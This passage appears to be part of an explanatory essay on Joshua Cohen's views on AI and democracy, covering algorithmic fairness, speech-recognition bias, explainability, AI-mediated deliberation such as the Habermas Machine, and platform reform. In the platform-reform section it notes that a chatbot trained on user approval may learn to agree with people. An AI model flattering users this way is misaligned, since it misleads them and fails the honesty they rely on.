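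Another candidate is a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which Princeton University's syllabus assigns the week before the Cohen and Liu manuscript. They gave 758 management consultants business tasks. With AI, the consultants who had scored below average improved by 43 percent, and those above average by 17 percent. On a task chosen to be beyond the model's abilities, consultants using AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer.

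These results show that AI can narrow gaps in performance, but the difference principle is about what people end up with. If a new support agent becomes nearly as good as a veteran, the company might raise the new agent's pay. It could also cut the veteran's pay, hire fewer people, or keep the profit. The least advantaged may not have a job at all, and even the weaker scorers in the second experiment were management consultants. Both studies also tested AI that helped a person do the work. A system that does the whole task may leave a low-skilled worker with no work to do. According to the abstract of Liu's February 2025 seminar at Princeton, experiments also often simplify how humans make decisions, which can bias estimates of an algorithm's effects.

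It is also unclear who has to follow the principle. Rawls meant it for a society's main institutions, such as its tax system and property law. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023), which applies Rawls to algorithms, cautions that "Not all decisions should be based on the difference principle." A bank that lent most to the applicants least able to repay would harm them and soon go out of business. Cohen's proposal is easier to defend as a guide for governments, which can fund research into tools for care workers or tax the profits of automation. That reading also fits his argument about kidneys, in which he emphasises public policy more than decisions by individual organisations.

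According to the abstract published by the Institute for Ethics in AI, the lecture would also address an implication of AI for "fair political liberties". This would connect the lecture most closely to Cohen's work on democracy, but neither Ward and Rivers nor Princeton's summaries of the joint work explain it. In Rawls's theory, political liberties need a fair value, meaning that people with similar ability and motivation should have roughly the same chance of influencing politics, whatever their wealth. AI could threaten this if it concentrated wealth, or if only rich campaigns could afford the best systems. Cohen's standard of equal communicative freedom suggests a similar concern, though his argument in the lecture may have been different.

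Tasioulas thought Cohen might be asking too much of the idea of fairness. At the workshop he recalled the judge Lord Bingham's expansive account of the rule of law, which Tasioulas believed had overburdened that concept, and asked, "where does fairness stop?" He suggested treating algorithmic fairness as one value among many.

Religious accommodation gives this objection some force. A cruel choice between a job and a belief seems wrong mainly because it burdens freedom of conscience, and calling it unfair adds little. Cohen could answer that, for Rawls, liberty of conscience is one of the fair terms on which people cooperate. The dispute is then partly about words, but the wording matters because someone who treats liberty, opportunity and income all as matters of fairness may find it harder to notice when they conflict.

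Rivers quotes only one sentence of Cohen's reply, in which Cohen complains that people in AI ethics justify their work by its practical importance and then do it in a way "too distant from the practice". This doesn't answer Tasioulas, but it explains why Cohen used so many examples about application forms and kidneys in an abstract lecture.

### Agreeing on cases before definitions

Cohen had defended this attention to cases at the 2021 panel, when an audience member asked how a democracy could agree on fairness for algorithms if ideas of fairness vary so much between cultures. He said that if you ask a room of people to define fairness, their answers will be "all over the place", but that people disagree much less about whether a particular thing is fair.

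Cohen's example was speech recognition. According to the University of Oxford's captions, he cited a year-old story in "the Times" reporting that existing systems made more errors on African-American vernacular English. Cohen said he knew nobody who thought this was fine, or who thought it fair to tell speakers to switch to another dialect.

The story was almost certainly about a 2020 study by Allison Koenecke and colleagues. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) recounts that they tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. On average, the systems got about 35 of every 100 words wrong for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. The system from Apple, Cohen's employer, did worst, with 45 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 23 for white speakers. The gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, so different vocabulary could not explain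 it.

Later researchers have found similar problems with other dialects. *This Wasn't Made for Me* describes a study of four varieties of English in the Pacific Northwest. Systems made the fewest errors on white speakers' English, followed by African American, Yakama and Chicano English. In another study, systems failed to recognise the habitual "be", as in "she be working", meaning she usually works. *This Wasn't Made for Me* attributes the gaps mainly to training data that is largely standard American English.

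The exact size of the gap is less certain. Koenecke and colleagues took their Black and white speakers from different collections of interviews, so differences in recording quality may account for part of it. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) cites a re-examination of the racial gap that focuses on this kind of confounding. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026) studies how two widely used models handle pronunciations such as "tes" for "test".

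Cohen's example partly supports him. Nearly everyone can agree that the gap is unfair without a theory of what makes it unfair. But a company that wants to fix it has to decide how small a gap is acceptable, and whether to spend its budget first on the dialect with the most speakers or the one with the most errors. People who agreed about the problem may disagree about the remedy, and their reasons will start to look like competing definitions of fairness. Cohen acknowledged that hard cases would remain.

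His advice is also in slight tension with the 2024 lecture, in which he said that discussions of algorithmic fairness need to start with a view of what fairness is. The two can be reconciled if they answer different questions. Citizens can agree that something is wrong without a theory, and a theory can then reveal wrongs that the familiar cases leave out, such as the patients missing from the kidney list. Cohen described the philosopher's job in roughly this way in 2021, when he said that philosophers don't teach people morality but help clarify moral thinking that most people are already capable of.

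### Why explanations matter

A person may also want to know why an algorithm reached its decision. Landemore said on the panel that an aeroplane passenger may not care whether a robot is flying, but a convicted criminal cares very much about the reasons for a sentence. Tasioulas connected this to the duty of civility, and quoted the computer scientist Judea Pearl's complaint that when a system built on deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, goes wrong, its users have no idea what to fix. Tasioulas then asked Cohen what he would say to someone who simply wanted the right decision.

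Cohen replied that the problem is specific to deep learning rather than AI in general, and that it is easy to exaggerate, since many researchers are working out what happens inside these networks. He said people want explanations because the systems fail. If one classifies your dog as a dishtowel, you want to know how it reached that result. He thought the word "explainability" covered about 18 different concerns, and said that distinguishing them would be a fantastic project for a philosopher starting out.

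On this account, systems need less explanation as they improve. A completely reliable system would need little, even if nobody understood how it worked. That seems right for the aeroplane, since passengers can judge an autopilot by whether planes land safely, and an airline that publishes its safety record has treated them with respect.

Sentencing is different because it has no equivalent of a safe landing. A court can check whether four years was the correct sentence only by examining the reasons for it, such as the harm done and the defendant's record. Calling an opaque sentencing system reliable assumes that someone has already decided what makes a sentence right, and the defendant is entitled to dispute that decision. A judge who justified a sentence only by saying that the system is never wrong would breach the duty of civility, even if the sentence were just.

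To meet the duty, officials who use an algorithm could be required to give reasons that people can challenge, as judges do for defendants who appeal. Those reasons would have to be the ones that determined the result, not a persuasive justification written afterwards. Officials would not have to describe every connection in the network, just as judges can give reasons without anyone inspecting their neurons. Cohen did not draw this conclusion on the panel, but his account of civility supports it, and it gives people a claim to reasons that would remain even if the technology improved.

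Cohen came closest to the issue at the end of the evening, when Tasioulas read out a question about a future AI that could write perfectly just laws. The captions don't show who replied, but the reply follows Tasioulas's call on Cohen. The speaker compared such a system to God and hoped it would be a hidden god, with the good grace to let people go on making a mess, and sometimes a blessing, of their own lives.

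## Can AI help citizens deliberate, and what does Cohen propose?

Cohen and Fung think digital technology could still do a lot for democracy, and their proposals aim to improve discussion among citizens. A harder question is whether AI should take over some of the discussion, or even the decisions. An audience member asked the extreme version of this question in the last few minutes of the 2021 panel.

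### An AI that writes perfect laws

A colleague of Tasioulas asked the panel to imagine that an artificial general intelligence could one day write legislation that was as just as possible. The questioner appears in the University of Oxford's captions as "Ted Lieutenant" and is probably the political philosopher Ted Lechterman. In his scenario, citizens would remain politically equal because none of them would have any influence. He asked whether this would reveal what democracy is worth.

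If democracy were only a way of getting good laws, nobody would need it once a machine could make better ones. Cohen thinks democracy also has value in itself and need only be "pretty good" at solving problems, so a democracy that makes tolerable decisions is still justified even if a machine would do better. The equality in the example also falls short of his standard, because nobody has a good chance of influence.

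At the event, he said only that he hoped such an AI would be a hidden god and leave people to their "crookedly timbered lives". The phrase alludes to Kant's remark that nobody can build anything entirely straight from the crooked timber of humanity.

This is more a hope than an argument, and the people who suffer most from bad laws could object to it. An unjust law today may be a mistake that legislators didn't know how to avoid, but if they refused a perfect alternative, they would be choosing the injustice. Cohen could reply that people would have to debate the machine's laws to find out whether they were just, which brings back the discussion the machine was supposed to replace. The question rules out that reply by assuming the laws are perfect, but no real system could guarantee that.

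Landemore gave a different answer, saying it depends on how much people care about having reasons for what they do and on whether they want a master. Earlier she had retold a story from the political scientist Robert Dahl about Danish Vikings travelling up a French river. When a messenger asked for their master's name, they replied that they had none, because they were all equals. Landemore thought that living without a master could matter more than getting the right results, at least until the mistakes became too serious. An AI that explained every law would give people reasons, but they would still be living under it. Cohen's hidden god keeps its power and only declines to use it, so the Vikings might still have considered it a master.

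### Elections or lotteries

Landemore objects to a class of elected rulers too. On the panel, she argued that it was a mistake to reinvent democracy around elections in the eighteenth century. She would have citizens chosen by lot serve in the legislature and in the administrative bodies where she thinks most law is made. Executives would go back to carrying out laws instead of making them. This would not be direct democracy, because only some citizens would serve at any time.

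Cohen would keep elected institutions and pair them with the informal public sphere, but Landemore doubted that the informal public sphere could produce a sensible agenda. Her main example of a better method was France's citizens' convention on climate change. Its 150 members, chosen by lot, had to find socially just ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 40 percent from 1990 levels. Tenants and landlords disagreed about compulsory home renovations, but by Landemore's account the members convinced one another and approved their proposals by margins of around 85 percent.

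Cohen said he agreed with her, and the convention does look like the reasoning among equals that he hopes for. But the French government dropped or weakened many of the convention's proposals before parliament passed a climate law in 2021. Landemore could argue that this happens when citizens advise and politicians decide. Cohen could reply that the 150 members had persuaded one another but not the other 67 million people in France, who had taken no part in the discussion.

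Landemore hopes AI can help with this problem of scale. She imagined a "Citizen Book", a non-profit version of Facebook where AI would help people compare candidates and understand the issues in electronic referendums. She also mentioned an automated facilitator, developed by the Stanford political scientist James Fishkin, that could make citizens' assemblies cheaper to run. Most ambitiously, she suggested that AI might connect enough people for a whole country to deliberate without representatives, though she wasn't sure this was remotely possible.

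By 2024 her doubt had become a dilemma. At the workshop after Cohen's Oxford lecture, she suggested that people may have to give up either on fully effective mass deliberation with AI or on deliberative democracy as a theory of political legitimacy, according to Rivers in *AI-Enabled Democracy and Corporate Democratization*. Rivers does not give the steps of her argument, but they are fairly easy to reconstruct. If a law is legitimate only when it comes from an exchange of reasons among everyone it binds, a country of millions needs a way for everyone to take part. If AI can't provide one, either very few laws are legitimate or their legitimacy has another source.

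Tasioulas asked why Landemore put so much weight on legitimacy, when deliberative democracy has other merits. The dilemma is less of a problem for Cohen because his view does not require everyone to deliberate in a single process. Voters authorise the decision-makers, and discussions in thousands of places influence their decisions. The drawback, which is close to Landemore's original complaint, is that nobody can say exactly when or how the public reached its view.

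### The Habermas Machine

Four months after the workshop, Michael Henry Tessler, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind, published the best-known test of AI as a mediator. They tested their system, the Habermas Machine, in experiments with more than 5,700 people in the United Kingdom.

Participants in small groups each wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model used these opinions to draft many group statements. A second model predicted how each participant would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predictions to choose one. Participants then criticised the chosen statement, and the system revised it.

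The researchers compared the machine with a human mediator by asking one participant in each group to write a rival statement. The other participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points over the process. The researchers found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly of about 200 people representative of the UK population.

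A score of 56 percent is a narrow win, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. Group members never spoke to one another. They received a statement that most of them could accept, but not the chance to explore interests and ideas together, which Cohen says people need. Still, they supplied opinions and criticisms, so they had far more influence than people ruled by a perfect AI legislator would have.

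Language models have improved greatly since 2024, and the quality of the drafts is probably no longer the main obstacle. Getting people to take part may be harder. In 2025 Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch reported a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany. Some read that AI would help run a deliberation, and others read that humans would. Those who read about AI were less willing to join and expected a worse discussion. The experiment measured reactions to a description, and people might feel differently after trying such a system.

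### Keeping AI out of the decision

*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) is the most thorough criticism of such projects. It reviews projects that use language models to summarise what people say, combine opinions into shared statements, stand in for voters, or facilitate discussion. It mentions the Habermas Machine only in passing, but most of its objections apply to that system too.

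Lazar and Manuali doubt that better-worded compromises would solve much. A statement may win wide support because it is vague enough to hide a disagreement. Participants in experiments also have little at stake and some reason to be open-minded, unlike a landlord facing a costly renovation order. Lazar and Manuali suspect that almost any method of making decisions would look good in such experiments.

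They also ask why the losing side should accept the result. After a majority vote, the losers can count the votes and see why they lost. They can't check a language model's statement this way, and another run might have produced a different one. In one project that Lazar and Manuali discuss, 84 percent of participants said that an AI-written statement captured their view excellently or exceptionally. The other 16 percent were less satisfied, and they might protest much more if the statement were about to become law. The Habermas Machine only partly avoids this problem, because anyone can inspect its voting rule, but not how the models produced the drafts and predicted rankings that the rule is applied to.

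Using AI to stand in for voters raises a different difficulty, because even a perfect proxy would vote on the opinions the voter already holds. Lazar and Manuali value the chance to change one's mind after meeting someone who disagrees, which nobody can delegate to a machine. Cohen values democracy in itself for a similar reason.

Lazar and Manuali's worries about summaries depend more on the state of the technology. When researchers used language models to summarise public comments on American AI policy in 2023, the models often changed the meaning in small but significant ways. Models also tended to reproduce common opinions and miss unusual ones, so a summary could leave out the few people a policy would seriously harm. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, and Lazar and Manuali accept that good enough summaries could help governments use public comments. Better models would do less to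 answer their objection that the losing side needs a procedure it can check for itself.

Lazar and Manuali conclude that language models should not be used in formal decisions but could strengthen the informal public sphere. Models could reorder social media feeds, translate official documents, or explain them to people who find them difficult. The online forums from some of the projects could also be useful, provided nobody treats their output as a decision. This fits Cohen's division between discussion and binding decisions better than Landemore's hopes. But the persuasion experiments of 2025 suggest that a chatbot can do damage without any formal role, so the informal sphere needs safeguards too.

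### Cohen and Fung's proposals

Cohen and Fung end their 2021 chapter with what they call tentative suggestions for government action, platform reform and the responsibilities of citizens. These suggestions address social media and predate ChatGPT. Their 2023 article is about the digital public sphere in general, so applying either work to chatbots is extrapolation.

Cohen and Fung set a limit on government action in the 2023 article. They say that protecting speech from viewpoint regulation, meaning rules that favour or penalise particular opinions, helps citizens form their own views and hold powerful people to account. By extension, a government could require a company to disclose who pays to influence a chatbot's answers, but could not require answers that flatter the government.

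Public policy could also support journalism. Lazar cites the 2021 chapter in arguing that societies and platform companies probably have a special duty to repair the harm social media did to the news industry. Chatbots could add to that harm. If the tenant in the housing dispute learns about the council's plan from a chatbot that drew on the local newspaper, the newspaper may earn nothing. In 2009, Cohen worried about a similar loss of income.

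For a social network, platform reform could mean changing what the feed promotes. A chatbot has no feed, but its developers choose what to reward in training. If they reward answers that users like, the chatbot may learn to agree with people, which teaches them little. A company that accepted Cohen's conditions could test whether the tenant gets the best case for the new flats as well as the case against them, and whether a homeowner who asks the same question gets the same facts.

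The 2023 article focuses on citizens. Habermas Forum's *Symposium on "Ein neuer Strukturwandel der Öffentlichkeit"* lists it among a group of papers on Habermas's recent book about the public sphere. Habermas observed that printing made everyone a potential reader, that people took a long time to learn to read, and that digital media now make everyone a potential author. Cohen and Fung say that a concern for truth requires citizens to be able to distinguish information from propaganda, both when they read and when they write. By that standard, someone who posts a chatbot's paragraph is responsible for whether it is true.

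It may be too much to ask people to check what a chatbot tells them, since it can make dozens of claims in ten minutes and few people have the time. Lazar says of social media that simply asking people to be nicer and more truthful is "obviously not going to cut it". Cohen and Fung don't rely on such requests alone, and say that good results also depend on regulation and design. For chatbots, good results probably have to depend more on regulation and design, because the company can test its model on thousands of questions and a user can't.

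Cohen added two measures on the 2021 panel. One was stronger competition policy, which he discussed mainly in connection with Facebook. His point that a free service can harm its users by getting worse also applies to free chatbots. Regulators could ask whether a dominant company had weakened its privacy terms or let advertisers influence its answers once users had nowhere else to go. Competition would do less to widen the range of views people hear if rival companies trained their models on similar text and the models left out the same things.

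The other measure was technical protection of privacy, and it was not specific to social media. An audience member had asked whether companies that use personal data should have fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act in another person's interest. A speaker who is almost certainly Cohen had no objection, but wanted technology to back them up because any store of data attracts attackers. According to the University of Oxford's captions, the speaker listed several tools:

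- collecting only the data that a service needs, and deleting it after a fixed time
- processing data on the user's own device
- secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer that the rest of the system can't read
- differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal very little about any one person

Cohen said these tools also protect an organisation from its own temptation to misuse the data. Apple, his employer, promotes several of them as advantages of its products, though that does not make them a bad idea. A chatbot that ran on the tenant's phone could answer questions about eviction without sending them to anyone. The most capable models are too large for a phone, so a tenant using one would have to rely on the questions being processed securely elsewhere and deleted promptly.

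### Lazar's theory of communicative justice

Lazar thinks a theory of the public sphere should go further. In *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, he argues that philosophers have concentrated on free expression, which mainly limits when powerful institutions may interfere. This gives platforms little guidance, because any design affects who talks to whom. He compares platforms to an authority that chooses a community's language and can revise it at any time. Such an authority can't leave speech alone, and it needs to know what the language is for.

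His other reason is that acts that are almost harmless individually can together cause serious harm. Lazar imagines a man in a tank and a thousand people with buttons, each of which has a one in 1,000 chance of flooding the tank. If everyone presses, the man has about a 63 percent chance of drowning. Insulting or radicalising posts can add up in the same way. Banning each author would be excessive, so Lazar would have the platform make the posts less visible, because the platform combines them into a serious harm.

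Cohen's framework already meets much of this challenge, though three disagreements remain. Lazar names Cohen and Fung as notable exceptions to his complaint about political philosophers. Free expression is only one of their four opportunities. The others concern reliable information, varied views and joint action, and a platform could use all of them as design goals.

The first difference is over whether speakers have a claim to be heard. Cohen and Fung defend a fair opportunity for expression but say that it "is not a right to have others listen". Lazar thinks people do have some claim to an audience, although they can forfeit it by what they say. He would give speakers fair equality of opportunity to gain attention, and would take special care that marginalised groups are not worse served as audiences. The two views are closer than they seem, because by Cohen's standard a chance to speak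 where nobody will ever listen is not a good one.

Lazar also rejects the duty of civility as a standard for online debate. He thinks privileged people find it easier to present their demands as reasoned arguments about the common good. He asks only that people tolerate and trust one another enough to talk and to accept fair decisions. Cohen's version is less exclusive than Lazar's objection suggests, since it does not require polish or politeness. Chatbots may also help people who find formal argument hard. But Lazar's standard is easier to meet, and a public that met it would be better off than many publics are now.

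The third disagreement is about democracy. Cohen and Fung judge the public sphere by what democracy needs, while Lazar wants publics that can hold any powerful institution to account, including unelected ones such as a university or a global technology company. That standard gives him a more direct way to assess AI companies. He also says his theory would apply to language models if they replaced platforms as the main channel for public communication.

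Cohen's comments at the 2023 Stanford seminar do not appear to be public, but Lazar's book, *Connected by Code*, will include a response to Cohen's written commentary. The Institute for Ethics in AI describes the 2026–27 Oxford colloquium as a series of non-technical talks. There is no public record that Cohen's session in the colloquium has taken place.

Lazar's lecture includes a question similar to the one about perfect laws. He imagines an advanced AI that governs all public communication, protects everyone's rights and shares the benefits fairly, and he asks what would give it the right to rule. He thinks good results would not be enough, because people disagree about what communication is for and the authority to settle such disagreements has to be democratic. Cohen's hope for a hidden god is harder to apply here, because an AI that carries people's conversations has to decide what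 each of them sees first, while one that writes laws could stay out of the way.
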